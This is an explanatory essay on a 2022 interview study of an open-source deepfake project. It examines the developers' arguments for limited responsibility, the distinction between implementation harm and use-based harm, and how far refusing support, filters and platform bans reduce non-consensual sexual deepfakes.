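# Ethics in an open-source deepfake project: the 2022 study by Widder, Nafus, Dabbish and Herbsleb

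## The study and the kind of harm it examined

A deepfake is a video or image in which AI replaces one person's likeness with another's. Much of the software for making deepfakes is open source, so anyone may read, change, share and run its code. In their 2022 paper *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues studied how the people around one such project reason about the ethics of their work. Most interviewees thought they could not control what others did with the software. They pointed to the project's licence, and many added that a tool is neutral or that the technology would advance without them. The project's leaders nonetheless set rules for their community and refused to help people who broke them.

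The licence's history goes back to Richard Stallman. He founded the Free Software Foundation after he found that he could not repair a broken printer because he had no way to edit its proprietary software, according to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022). He responded by giving users rights against the makers of software. The GNU Project, which Stallman also started, lists four: to run a program, to study and change its source code, to redistribute exact copies, and to distribute modified versions. The first, called Freedom 0, is the right to run a program for "any purpose", according to the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, so a developer who grants it gives up the right to object to how the program is used.

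The GNU General Public License, or GPL, grants all four freedoms on one condition: whoever distributes a modified version must do so on the same terms. Programmers often exercise these rights by forking, that is, by copying a project's code into a new repository and developing it separately. They need nobody's permission. (Open source later dropped some of free software's ideology, but Widder and colleagues use the one term for both.)

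### A project with its own rules

The software in the study began as the first widely available face-swapping algorithm, which an anonymous Reddit user posted in a forum devoted to putting female celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. According to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), the forum existed from 2 November 2017 until Reddit removed it on 7 February 2018. The project's first leader copied the algorithm to GitHub, a site where programmers store code and track changes. New leaders later rewrote the code and chose the GPL as its license.

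They also posted a statement on the project's GitHub page that defends the public release of the software, citing art, political commentary and the chance to learn about AI, and declines to support uses that are non-consensual, illegal, unethical or even questionable. Users who want help go to a chat server or a self-hosted message board, and 500 or more are often online at once. Both have a "Safe For Work" rule, and even discussing sexual content on the chat server brings an immediate ban. The project belongs to no company, though it accepts donations. Leaders choose new leaders informally, by inviting people who have contributed code or made unusually good deepfakes into private channels.

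Widder and colleagues treated the project as an extreme case, unusual enough to bring out reasoning that stays unspoken elsewhere. Someone who writes face-swapping software in public can hardly avoid explaining who is responsible for its misuse, while someone who writes spreadsheet software may never have to.

To show what was at stake, Widder and colleagues relied on Ajder and colleagues' estimate that 96% of online deepfakes in 2019 were non-consensual pornography. Ajder and colleagues worked for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, and counted 14,678 videos in June and July of that year. Of these, 13,254 were on sites dedicated to deepfake pornography and 802 on mainstream pornography sites, leaving 622 of other kinds. The count covered non-pornographic deepfakes less fully. On YouTube it included only channels that mostly or wholly published deepfakes, because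 a keyword search returned too many videos *about* deepfakes, so it missed satirical clips on ordinary channels. Still, the team would have had to miss more than 13,000 other videos for pornography to fall below half, which seems unlikely for public sites in 2019. The figure is now out of date and covers only English-language sources. It also doesn't show what share of this project's users made pornography.

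### Eleven interviews

David Gray Widder, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, approached the project's leaders and wrote a recruitment message with them, and one leader posted it on the chat server. Eleven people completed interviews. Some wrote or tested code, some supported users or moderated discussion, and others used the software as a hobby or for a living. They had a median of seven years of programming experience, two years of experience with AI and two years with the project. All identified as male, most came from the United States or Europe, and the most common age band was 35 to 44.

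Widder conducted the interviews one-to-one because the subject was sensitive. They were semi-structured, meaning that Widder came with questions but followed the conversation where it led. Two were held by text chat for accessibility, and the others were mostly video calls lasting 30 to 93 minutes. The researchers also observed discussion in the chat rooms and work on GitHub. They coded the data inductively, drawing themes from the interviews instead of fixing categories beforehand. They arranged the themes in a hierarchy and went back over the whole dataset when new ones turned up.

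A method like this can show which arguments people in a community can draw on and how those arguments fit together, but not how common they are. When Widder and colleagues write "many participants", they mean many of the eleven people in the study.

Recruitment probably biased the sample too. One of the project's leaders posted the recruitment message, and people who used the software in ways the leaders had banned had little reason to answer it. The researchers chose this project for its public ethical stand, so developers elsewhere may well think less about misuse. Widder and colleagues caution that what people report in interviews may explain little about how they behave. They also observed the project's chat and GitHub, which helps somewhat, but most of the evidence still comes from interviews.

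Nobody depicted in a deepfake took part in the study. Its account of what victims suffer, including anxiety, illness and job loss, comes from earlier research. The participants were eleven men, who could easily overlook parts of a harm that falls overwhelmingly on women. Widder and colleagues note this contrast and leave the analysis of gender to later work.

Intel Labs, where Nafus worked, paid for part of the research. It is hard to see which way that would bias the findings about a volunteer project. Intel also makes graphics processors used for AI, so its funding is more relevant to one of the paper's closing questions, about how makers of such processors see their own responsibility. The paper leaves that question open.

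### Faults in software and harmful uses of it

Widder and colleagues used their interviews to distinguish two kinds of harm, a distinction that applies well beyond deepfakes. Implementation harm comes from faults in code, algorithms or data that developers can fix without changing what the software is for. Use-based harm comes from what people do with the software, and no technical improvement removes it. As a rough test, a harm is use-based if it would remain even if the software worked perfectly for everyone.

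Widder, Nafus, Dabbish and Herbsleb place harms from a program's implementation and harms from its use at the ends of a continuum because design and use are hard to separate. A program's features make some uses easy and others difficult, so implementation decisions affect how likely a given misuse is.

One participant recalled a closed-source deepfake app whose developer had added a cryptocurrency miner, code that uses the computer's processing power to earn digital money for someone else. Widder and colleagues do not name the app, but the story fits the one in Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes FakeApp tool (briefly) includes cryptominer* (2018). FakeApp mined while it was training a model, when the computer was already working so hard that its owner would not notice the extra load. This is implementation harm, even though the fault was deliberate, because the app works just as well without the miner.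 The developer removed the miner within a day, but the app could still be used to put anyone's face into a pornographic clip.

The episode is weaker evidence for the value of open code than it sounds, though, because FakeApp's users objected to the miner without having the source code. One pointed out that the file was 100 kilobytes smaller without the miner. The developer said that the miner was optional and that the app's list of changes had disclosed it. A better example is the deepfake website described in Motherboard's *Surprise, Surprise*. In that case, a forum member warned about a miner, and reporters confirmed it by reading the page's source code.

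In *Episode 4*, a podcast interview from the Open Source Initiative, Widder gives the biased recidivism predictor as an example of implementation harm. Such a system estimates whether a defendant will offend again, and bad data or code can skew the scores against some groups. COMPAS, a proprietary predictor used across the US justice system, illustrates the problem with secrecy. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) partly reconstructed the model and found that its scores did not seem to vary linearly with age, contrary to its documentation. The news organisation ProPublica had assumed a linear relationship when it concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, so Rudin and colleagues rejected that conclusion. They argue that the error would probably never have arisen if the model had been open.

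The recidivism predictor is a less clear case of implementation harm than Widder's example suggests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, find that race raises COMPAS scores, and that developers can reduce the bias without losing the accuracy that matters. But they trace part of the problem to the choice of what to predict. Reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist, so these models learn from rearrests, which also reflect whom the police choose to arrest. Predicting something else would change the model's purpose as much as it would repair the model. Even if the scores were flawless, whether a court should detain someone because of a forecast would remain an open question.

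The extreme case is a system that nobody should want to repair. In *A Mulching Proposal*, a satire that Widder and colleagues cite, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) imagined a company whose algorithm selects friendless old people for drones to collect and a factory to turn into food. Their mock audit finds the algorithm unfair because it selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but as few as 0.7% of some other groups. Engineers add data on 3,000 more people, after which every group's rate is between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for white cisgender men is unchanged, so the company has achieved fairness by killing more people from the other groups.

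*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) has since used the same joke to satirize "pluralistic alignment", the effort to make language models reflect the values of many different communities. It describes an imaginary company that lets each community configure whom to mulch.

The mulching satire is enough to show that a system can pass every technical check and still be monstrous, but it is an imperfect comparison for deepfakes. Mulching has no innocent use, whereas satirists and abusers use the same face-swapping code, so a developer who refuses to build that code refuses both groups.

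A hypothetical face-swapper that works badly on dark skin would give dark-skinned actors and satirists worse results than others. This is clearly an implementation harm, and better training data might fix it, but that would also make it easier to put dark-skinned people into pornography without their consent. There is a similar real case in *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a paper on transferring one person's facial identity onto another's performance in still images. In 88% of benchmark pairs, the method made skin lighter than it was in the image supplying the performance. The method's developers acknowledge that rendering identity more faithfully increases the risk of non-consensual imagery.

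Critics of face recognition have encountered the same difficulty. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies AI's social effects, links this difficulty to Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term "predatory inclusion", which describes supposedly inclusive programmes that do marginalised people more harm than good.

The bias is still not worth keeping. A bad face-swap can humiliate the person in it, and any protection the bias gives will last only until somebody trains a better model. The case shows that one change to a program can reduce one harm and increase another. A developer can use the continuum to help locate the cause of each harm, but not to weigh the two against each other.

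### What outsiders can see in open code

Suppose an outsider suspects that the imagined face-swapper fails on dark skin. She downloads the code, along with the trained model if the project publishes one, and runs them on photographs she chooses. Anyone who doubts her results can repeat the test. If the results are poor, she looks for the cause, perhaps in the training data or in a step that confuses shadow with skin. She can see in the project's GitHub history which account added the step. She can propose a correction, and if the leaders turn it down, she can fork the project and publish a repaired version.

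Widder and colleagues draw on a 2003 argument by Frances Grodzinsky and colleagues that open-source contributors answer to their peers because each part of the code has an identifiable author. The argument assumes that someone inspects the code, and it works less well for AI than for older software because a model's behaviour depends on its training data and learned parameters as well as on code that a person can read.

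Suppose instead she suspects that someone is using the software to make pornography of a colleague. She can't find out by reading the code, because it is the same whether its user is making a parody or an abusive video. The user downloaded a copy, ran it at home on photographs she has never seen, and sent the result to a private group, none of which changed the repository. The openness that helped her with the first problem also helped the abuser, who could study working techniques without having to rebuild them.

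Developers occasionally learn how their software is misused. One leader sometimes found out about pornographic uses from crash reports. But crash reports come from runs that failed, so they don't show the successful misuse that does the damage.

Closing the source code would not by itself let developers see how people use their software. One participant pointed out that a company that swaps faces on its own servers can inspect and filter what people upload. The maker of a closed program that runs on the user's own computer cannot do this. DeepNude, a commercial app that made fake nudes from photographs of clothed women, came out on 23 June 2019, and its creators took their website down within days. Ajder and colleagues found others repackaging the software and distributing it through torrent sites and code repositories. So the contrast that Widder and colleagues draw between open-source and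 company software depends partly on where the program runs, because a maker can lose control of a downloadable app even if its source code stays secret.

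## How the developers explained their limited responsibility

Most of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed thought they had little control over misuse of the software. Some pointed to the licence, to rival projects, or to users, who decide what to do with a tool. Others thought the danger was smaller than it looked, either because deepfakes teach people to doubt video or because convincing ones are hard to make. They relied on different arguments, and some disagreed with each other.

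Coraline Ada Ehmke directs the Organization for Ethical Source, which promotes licences that forbid harmful uses. In her talk *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source* she reduces the arguments to four, which she calls Freedom Zero, Open, Tech is Just a Hammer, and Inevitability. On the podcast Dead Code she credited this list to the paper, but the list is her own, and the paper does not number the arguments. Her "Open" argument is that publishing the source code is a sufficient remedy, but it is not sufficient for harm that comes from how people use the software. She leaves out the claims about doubt and difficulty.

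### The licence

The developers used the licence to argue that they were not responsible for misuse. They reasoned that Freedom 0 lets anyone run the software for any purpose, so they could not control what people did with it, and that nobody is responsible for what they cannot control. One leader said, "There are no restrictions on it. And we can't do anything about that."

The GPL restricts the developers less than their explanation suggests. They cannot forbid a use, but they don't have to add features, write tutorials or answer questions. According to Widder and colleagues, the leader who lamented his lack of control had helped to choose the licence, though he did not say he could have chosen differently. Volunteers who joined later have a better excuse, although they chose to contribute on those terms. One participant said, "There is no takesies-backsies," which is nearly right, since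 changing the licence would require the consent of many anonymous contributors.

Participants also treated some things as impossible that the licence allows. A moderator thought that giving up open source would "kill the project" and lose it free help, but those consequences didn't make the change impossible. Others opposed building in a watermark or a pornography filter because forcing one on people would "actively invade our user systems". The GPL lets developers include a filter and lets anyone else remove it, so this objection rests on the moral view that users should be free of the developers' control. Widder told the Open Source Initiative that rules which start in licences often become part of the culture, until developers feel that they neither can nor should control how people use their software. GitHub's guide to choosing a licence reinforced this attitude by pointing only to licences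 that grant Freedom 0 and warning that businesses and savvy developers "won't touch a project" without one.

Freedom 0 may still be worth defending as a moral principle. One participant said he aimed to make machine learning "as accessible as possible", and some accepted the risk of misuse for the sake of that access. But anyone who defends the principle this way has to weigh the benefits to users against the harm to others, and can no longer say that the matter is beyond their control.

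Ehmke objects that Freedom 0 serves software developers and ignores "collateral users", her term for people who have software used on them without their consent. Freedom 0 serves more than developers, because anyone who runs a program has it. But a woman whose face someone puts into a pornographic video may never run the program, and none of the four freedoms protects her.

### Others would build it anyway

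Many participants argued that deepfakes would advance without them and that stopping work would change nothing. The original algorithm was already in wide circulation and rival projects existed, so anyone who wanted a face-swap could get one elsewhere. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said. A leader thought somebody had probably used the software to try to influence an election, but said that person would otherwise have used another app.

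These premises support a weaker conclusion, that deepfake software will almost certainly exist whatever one developer does. His work may still affect how fast it improves, how good it gets and how many people can use it. Participants partly conceded this when they said that restrictions would only "delay" development. A delay matters to people who would otherwise have been put into pornography in the meantime. Widder adds that open-source projects are often short of labour, so a volunteer who takes his effort elsewhere can make a difference. A leader who rewrote the code would make more difference by leaving than someone who fixed a menu, because he is harder to replace.

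The argument also undermines the project's public defense of the release, which cites benefits such as political commentary. If rivals would have supplied the same software anyway, they would have supplied those benefits too, and the project could not take credit for them while denying blame for the pornography.

A developer could make a better case for continuing by pointing to the project's rivals. The leaders complained that another deepfake project's GitHub page linked directly to a pornography site and its forums for technical help. If their own project closed, some of its users might switch to that one. This could be a good reason to continue if their project's rules really do discourage misuse, but it assumes that the developers' choices make a difference.

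Widder and colleagues cite an essay on technological determinism by Chandler (1995), who warns that belief in unstoppable technology implies "a suspension of ethical judgement or social control". He also suggests that the belief can be self-fulfilling, because people who feel helpless do not intervene. He argues that societies can refuse a technology, pointing out that abandoning nuclear power would be very expensive but possible, given the political will.

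Nuclear power is an awkward comparison, though, because a government can order a handful of operators to close their reactors. Halting deepfake software would need agreement among open-source projects, companies and states that do not coordinate with each other. The participants were right that this would be difficult and that published code is hard to recall. One remembered that when GitHub removed a project used by music pirates, copies spread widely. But people can only copy code that already exists, so a developer who stops work still withholds the improvements he has not yet written.

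Some participants made the same argument about the law. "If you ban something, it just goes underground," one said. That is probably true, but underground software is harder to find, which would put off at least some casual users.

Ehmke answers the inevitability argument with a parable. A mysterious stranger asks a locksmith to open a safe, and the locksmith reasons that if he refuses, the stranger will go to the next locksmith. Ehmke objects that this reasoning lets people behave only as well as the least ethical person they can imagine. The parable is a good reply to developers who want to excuse their own part in the work. It is weaker on consequences, because the rivals that participants named were real and one developer's refusal may not prevent the harm.

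### Paint and Photoshop

One contributor said blaming the project would be "like blaming the people that make the paint and the canvas". He also thought it ridiculous to blame Photoshop when someone uses it to put one person's face on another's body. On this view, a tool has no moral character and each user decides what to do with it, so only the user is responsible for any harm. Another participant admitted that face-swapping has "a greater potential to harm people" than Photoshop, but still left its use to the individual's conscience.

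Paint is a poor comparison because it has so many uses and leaves the painter to make the image, while a face-swapper does one thing for people who could not do it by hand. Photoshop is closer, but few people would edit a face into all 1,800 frames of a one-minute video, at 30 frames a second, to humiliate somebody. Ehmke takes her label from Noam Chomsky's remark that a hammer can serve a house-builder or a torturer. She similarly argues that he meant very general technologies, such as the internet, and not products like drone navigation software.

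In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), the philosopher Bruno Latour argues against dividing the world into humans who act and objects that merely serve them. As FutureLearn, an online course provider, summarises his example, a shooting needs both a gun and a gunman, and the gun is neither the sole actor nor a neutral means. Chandler cites the political scientist Langdon Winner for a related view, that a design can open some options and close others whether or not the designer meant it to. Widder's own illustration is that you can throw a gun like a Frisbee, but it works badly as one.

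This shows that developers can influence what people do with a tool, though it doesn't settle how much blame a toolmaker deserves. One participant thought the project could use that influence. He said people who want to make abusive pornography "just want the end result" and have little interest in how the software works. Restrictions in the code "would stop a lot of people already", he said, though "very good programmers" could remove them. Widder calls such a restriction a speed bump. If the participant was right, the developers' choices affect how much abuse takes place, and they bear some responsibility for those choices, though this doesn't reduce the responsibility of the person who makes an abusive video.

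The view that tools are neutral is also in tension with the view that their development is inevitable. Chandler notes that some writers use neutrality to argue against technological determinism, because it leaves people free to decide what technology does. A developer who believes both thinks that users can choose to behave well with the software but that he cannot stop it from improving.

### More deepfakes, or worse ones

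The project's leaders also argued that wider use of deepfakes could make the public harder to fool, because people who had seen satirical ones would know that a video may be fake and check before believing the next. One leader called this inoculation, "teaching people not to just blindly believe what they see". Another participant thought that if only a few experts with huge budgets had Photoshop, people would be much less likely to question a doctored photograph.

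People may learn this way, but a few famous clips might teach them just as effectively as software that anyone can download. Doubt also has a drawback, because someone who distrusts all video will distrust genuine footage. One participant feared this: "It'll be scary if video evidence would never be trustable anymore."

Other participants took comfort in the poor quality of most deepfakes. They reasoned that a convincing one takes skill, patience and expensive hardware, and that people with bad intentions will seldom make the effort, so viewers will usually recognise a malicious deepfake as fake. A participant who had put Joe Biden's face on a singer from an internet meme doubted that anyone with a political agenda would work much harder than he had. One leader thought poor quality effectively labelled deepfakes as fake, since "Deepfake quality is not really there."

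As Widder and colleagues point out, the argument that difficulty limits misuse assumes that people with the skill to make convincing deepfakes also have scruples. It also assumes that the work will stay difficult, while the leaders were trying to make the results more realistic. One minor contributor speculated that the leaders kept the software hard to use in order to exclude people with bad intentions, but this is difficult to reconcile with their stated wish to open AI to everyone.

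Other software was already making deepfakes easier to create. In 2019, DeepNude offered fake nudes to people with no technical skill. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that, together with open-source face-swapping models, let such people make intimate images within minutes.

The inoculation and difficulty arguments are also in tension. Inoculation works best if the public often sees convincing deepfakes, but the difficulty of making them protects people only while they are rare. Crude deepfakes might teach viewers that fakes exist, but they would also teach viewers to look for crude faults, which would prepare them poorly for convincing fakes.

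Both arguments concern deception, so neither helps much with sexual deepfakes. Visitors to the Reddit forum where the algorithm first appeared knew the videos were fake, because the forum was for fakes. The philosopher Claire Benn argues that using a person, their likeness or their photograph to create pornography without their consent wrongs them. On her account, this is true even if nobody is fooled. One participant disagreed about images that stay private, and thought it fine to make what you like "as long as you don't hurt other people with it". But he too thought that posting such a video could hurt the person in it, and a caption saying it is fake would not change that.

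### Why developers disclaim responsibility

Engineers who write proprietary software talk in much the same way, so Freedom 0 cannot be the whole cause of these attitudes. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought dealing with that harm was someone else's job.

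Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that a programmer can use one without knowing how it works inside. Modularity allows large groups to build complicated systems, but it also encourages each programmer to ignore whatever is outside their own part, including the people the finished system may hurt. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, explains that modularity breaks up the knowledge people would need to feel responsible.

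The interviews contain examples from all along the chain. One participant, far from any end user, compared himself to someone who sells pipe-making equipment to a maker of gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation left the problem of bias to the client who would deploy the system. A technical lead at a firm making virtual-reality software for the defence industry was much closer to the customers, but was glad that programme managers stood between him and them. He said that someone on his team had met most of the current customers in person, but "that doesn't scale".

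Modularity explains well why these disclaimers appear where no open-source licence is involved, but it fits the deepfake project less well. Widder and Nafus's participants thought that developers gain control as software gets closer to a particular use, and a face-swapper is already very close to one. The project's leaders also ran the forums where users came for help, and knew what some of them wanted. Open source partly explains the mismatch, since many users are strangers who download the program and never contact the developers.

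Newton and Stanfill studied face-swap repositories on GitHub and found five themes: developers treat people as abstractions, distance their work from pornography, choose which sides of themselves to show, form a community, and are indifferent to harm. They blame what they call "toxic geek masculinity", which they attribute to open source's meritocratic ideals and male-centred culture. They think abstraction and a focus on technology disguise this culture.

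This helps explain a gender pattern that modularity does not. Modular thinking could lead a programmer to overlook any stranger, but face-swapping overwhelmingly hurts women, and its developers are mostly men. Some of the interviews with the deepfake developers suggest indifference. Asked how he would feel if someone used the project for something he disagreed with, one leader said, "I don't think I'd feel particularly bad about it", although it would bother him if something went viral with the project's name attached. Many others spoke of consent with reverence, so indifference does not describe the whole group. A culture specific to face-swapping also does not explain why the translation engineer made a similar excuse about a very different product.

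The two interview studies cannot isolate the effect of gender because they include almost no women in similar roles for comparison. All the deepfake interviewees identified as men, as did 26 of the 27 people Widder and Nafus interviewed.

How developers react to learning of misuse could help separate the explanations. If they disclaim responsibility because modularity keeps them ignorant, the news should make them feel more responsible, whereas indifferent developers should hardly react. The leader who came across pornographic uses in crash reports tried not to read those details, because "they're not important for what I'm doing". He granted that one could argue for banning the people involved, but he wanted the reports to improve the software. His reaction is consistent with indifference, but also with modular thinking if he saw his job as fixing crashes.

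Widder and Nafus's participants could be franker outside their working roles. One recalled people asking whether his work on AI was getting people killed by drones. He said, "You can't say it's not true because it is true," which would be a surprising answer from someone who was always indifferent.

Others found ways to act within their jobs. One team removed parts of its tools that would have made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies whose face it is. The team knew that anyone could still train a recognition model without its help. Widder and Nafus recommend thinking in "probabilities and frictions" like this, rather than asking whether a developer has full control or none.

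## What the developers and their hosts did to discourage misuse

The leaders of the deepfake project could not stop anyone from running the software, but they tried to discourage misuse by saying publicly what it was for and choosing whom to help. One developer admitted that their public statement was hard to enforce, because "we can't force our users to do anything." Widder and colleagues compare this approach to what the anthropologist Christopher Kelty calls a "punt to culture", in which developers rely on persuasion instead of legal or technical control.

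### Refusing to help

The leaders thought withholding technical help was their best means of control. They banned people who asked for advice on pornographic deepfakes, often after discussing the case in private. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," one said. Others saw withholding help as a choice about their own labour.

Refusing to help with misuse works only while the software is hard to use. A beginner who gets stuck has to ask for help and may have to reveal what he is making, but if the program works the first time, he never asks. He can also lie about his purpose, since a question about a blurred jawline is much the same whether the video is a parody or pornography. One leader recognized this, saying of people who misuse the software that "they're not going to tell us".

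Participants discouraged misuse for several reasons. One leader had no objection to pornography itself, but supported the ban on all requests for help with it because he could not check consent. The person in the video might be the user's wife, he said, or a neighbour's 12-year-old daughter, and he was not going to spend time finding out. Others thought of their families. One asked himself "would I show my mom?", and another objected to any fake that would fool a grandmother into thinking badly of someone. Professionals also relied on outside rules. One ran a marketing firm that followed journalists' standards, and another turned down pornographic commissions by telling clients that the work might be illegal.

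Reputation mattered too. Hobbyists labelled their deepfakes because they wanted credit for the work, and some professionals had started to say "synthetic media" to avoid the stigma of "deepfake". The leaders wanted people to be able to find the project without having to look through non-consensual pornography.

Concern for reputation gives developers less reason to act on misuse that nobody else can see. The leader who noticed pornographic uses in crash logs did not ban those users, though the leaders did ban people who openly asked for help with the same thing. Banning the users in the logs would at least have denied them support, and his repairs based on the logs made the program more reliable for them too. But users who expected him to police the logs might have stopped sending them, which would have made the software worse for everyone.

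Widder and colleagues write that the project's efforts "are having clear effects", citing users who thought the developers were doing all they could. This shows that those users knew about the norms, but it does not measure misuse.

*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test. MrDeepFakes was the largest open community for sexual deepfakes, with a video site, a marketplace for commissions and a forum where members taught each other. In October and November 2023, the researchers collected data on 42,986 videos, which had more than 1.5 billion views, and 43,350 forum posts. They also read 25 threads of guides and tutorials. They could not see private messages, and they excluded non-English discussion.

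Members made most of the videos with one of two open-source programs. They preferred DeepFaceLab, whose developer accepted sexual uses, to the other, whose developers would not discuss them. They also thought DeepFaceLab handled partly hidden faces better and ran on cheaper hardware, so the developers' attitudes were only one reason for the preference. Still, members mentioned those attitudes, which suggests that refusing support made a program less attractive to them. It did not stop them from making the videos, because they could use DeepFaceLab instead.

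The forum also supplied the help that other developers withheld. Of 3,256 threads in which users asked questions, 80.6% received a reply, with a median wait of 3.4 hours. People with accounts less than 45 days old started 39.3% of the threads. Anyone who still found the software too hard could pay someone else to make a video. The marketplace had 830 public requests for paid videos, and the average price was $87.50 in the few posts that gave one. Han and colleagues conclude that denying technical support is "not a viable intervention". Their conclusion is convincing when applied to people who found the forum, but the data cannot show how many people gave up before reaching it.

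Refusing to help has since become much less effective because newer tools need so little skill. Han and colleagues already found 17 repositories designed to work without a large collection of photographs, some of which supposedly needed only one image. By late 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, a user of a "nudifier", a service that makes fake nudes, needed only an internet connection and one photo, and so had no reason to ask a developer for help.

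### Filters and watermarks

The leaders also considered building restrictions into the software. These included a filter that would refuse to process pornographic images and a watermark, visible or hidden in the file, that would identify a video as a deepfake. A watermark could help against deception but would do little for a woman depicted in a sexual video that viewers already know is fake. A filter would help her more, but it could only detect nudity, not consent. It would block pornography that everyone involved had agreed to and allow a video without nudity that was made to ruin someone's reputation.

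The leaders decided against restrictions because they expected people to remove them. One predicted that users would move to a fork with no ethical guidelines or moderation, and said that restricting the software would be "shooting yourself in the foot". Another participant thought restrictions would stop many people because most misusers lack the skill to remove a filter, which could be true even if the leaders were also right.

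An invented example shows how the two claims fit together. Suppose that 100 people want to misuse the software and that 90 of them cannot remove its filter. If 60% of those 90 find an unfiltered copy, 54 people carry on with the copy and 36 give up. The 10 who can remove the filter also carry on, so the filter stops 36% of would-be misusers:

0.90 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.36

The number of people the filter stops depends heavily on how easily they can find a copy without it. If 20% of the 90 found one, the filter would stop 72 people, and if 95% did, it would stop four or five. One skilled programmer can supply everyone else, so the filter can fail even if most people cannot remove it themselves.

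The calculation leaves out the leader's worry about losing a moderated community. But people making parodies would have little reason to leave unless the filter blocked their work by mistake. The users most likely to leave would be the ones the leaders already refused to help, and the project had little influence over them.

Later evidence supports the prediction about forks. Han and colleagues found links on MrDeepFakes to nine forks of Roop, a face-swapping program with a filter for sexual content. Seven of the forks lacked Roop's protections. Forum members also had workarounds for three of nine tools that had safeguards and were presented as safe for work. The researchers reported no workarounds for the other six, perhaps because the safeguards held or because nobody on the forum wanted those tools enough to try.

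These counts cannot show how many people the safeguards stopped. In the invented example, a researcher who visited a forum for abusers might meet some of the 64 people who carried on, but none of the 36 who gave up. Everyone on the forum would have got past the filter, even if it had stopped 99 people out of 100, so visiting the forum would show only that the filter can fail. A better study would compare how many people tried to make abusive videos before and after a safeguard appeared, including people who never joined a forum.

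A filter could also stop many people without preventing much harm. About a third of the people who had uploaded videos to MrDeepFakes (657 of 1,880) produced more than 95% of the videos. If these prolific creators were also the most skilled, a filter that stopped only casual users would have had little effect on the site. It might do more to protect a student from a classmate who wants to make a single fake, since the classmate is less likely to have the skill or patience to get round it.

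### Pressure from hosts

The companies that host and index software can make unfiltered copies harder to find and change how developers behave. After news coverage linked the project in the study to non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub required a login to view its repository, and Discord, which hosted its chat, banned some of its members. One leader said the project wrote its public statements in response. He worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, partly because GitHub made this a condition of lifting the login requirement.

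Another leader remembered the statement as a spontaneous agreement: "We just all happened to be in the same place." Both accounts may be true, since the leaders could have shared a view before they had a reason to write it down. But the pressure clearly had an effect, and it seemed unfair to the leaders, who said that the rival project that linked to a pornography site had not faced the same restrictions. Widder and colleagues were not sure that the project they studied had broken GitHub's rules, and recommended that platforms publish clear policies on downstream use and enforce them consistently.

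GitHub proposed a clearer rule in April 2024 in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024). It would ban projects built to make non-consensual intimate imagery or disinformation with synthetic media, as well as projects that encourage or hint at doing so. GitHub modelled the rule on its malware policy, which allows code for security research but not projects that people are using in active attacks. The rule took effect after a 30-day comment period.

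In the public discussion titled *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, GitHub staff said the policy would not affect general-purpose tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. They said they would consider a project's context and how it described its intended use. One commenter replied that people commonly used Stable Diffusion to make deepfakes, so the policy would do little to prevent them. Another asked what would happen if a tool advertised itself as something else.

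DeepFaceLab's developer, who goes by iperov, joined the discussion to complain that GitHub was about to remove his repository. A GitHub employee said the company wanted the research to stay public and asked for "a few modifications". According to iperov, GitHub's support team told him to remove links to MrDeepFakes. He objected that the links led only to the forum, but people learned to make the videos there. Nothing in the public exchange suggests that GitHub asked him to change the software itself, which supports the commenters' point that a project could comply by changing its web page while its program stayed just as useful to abusers. Iperov also said he would now give a new face-replacement method only to "VIP customers" instead of publishing it.

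Accounts of what happened to the repository differ but are mostly compatible. A copy of iperov's GitHub profile from May 2024 lists DeepFaceLab as a public archive, so people could read and copy the code but not contribute to it. Han and colleagues report that GitHub disabled the repository in August 2024 for breaking its terms of service. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, describes this as a removal in its announcement *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*. But a notice on the repository's own page, iperov's *DeepFaceLab*, says that its owner archived it on 13 November 2024, and the page was still readable in October 2025. GitHub therefore seems to have disabled the repository and restored it by November, after which iperov archived it again. The later page doesn't link to MrDeepFakes, which no longer existed by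 then.

In May 2022, Google banned people from training deepfakes on Colab, a service that lends out powerful processors, some of them free. Han and colleagues found that MrDeepFakes members began reporting interrupted sessions the following month. Some found ways round the ban, while others considered paying another provider or buying their own hardware. Two years later, some members said they could still use Colab and others reported errors. The researchers conclude, from anecdotes on the forum, that such bans make deepfakes considerably more expensive without ending abuse. Members' descriptions of what they had lost are some of the researchers' best evidence that making deepfakes harder to produce matters, but they don't show how many people stopped altogether.

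Losing a service provider later did more damage to MrDeepFakes than any refusal of support. The site closed in 2025 because of the permanent loss of a "critical service provider" and of data, according to a notice quoted in 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*. The closure ended the forum's guides and quick answers, but nudifiers continued to grow. Indicator reports that the main site of one, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average for the six months to May. It is unclear whether MrDeepFakes users moved there, since Clothoff offers a different product and might have grown anyway.

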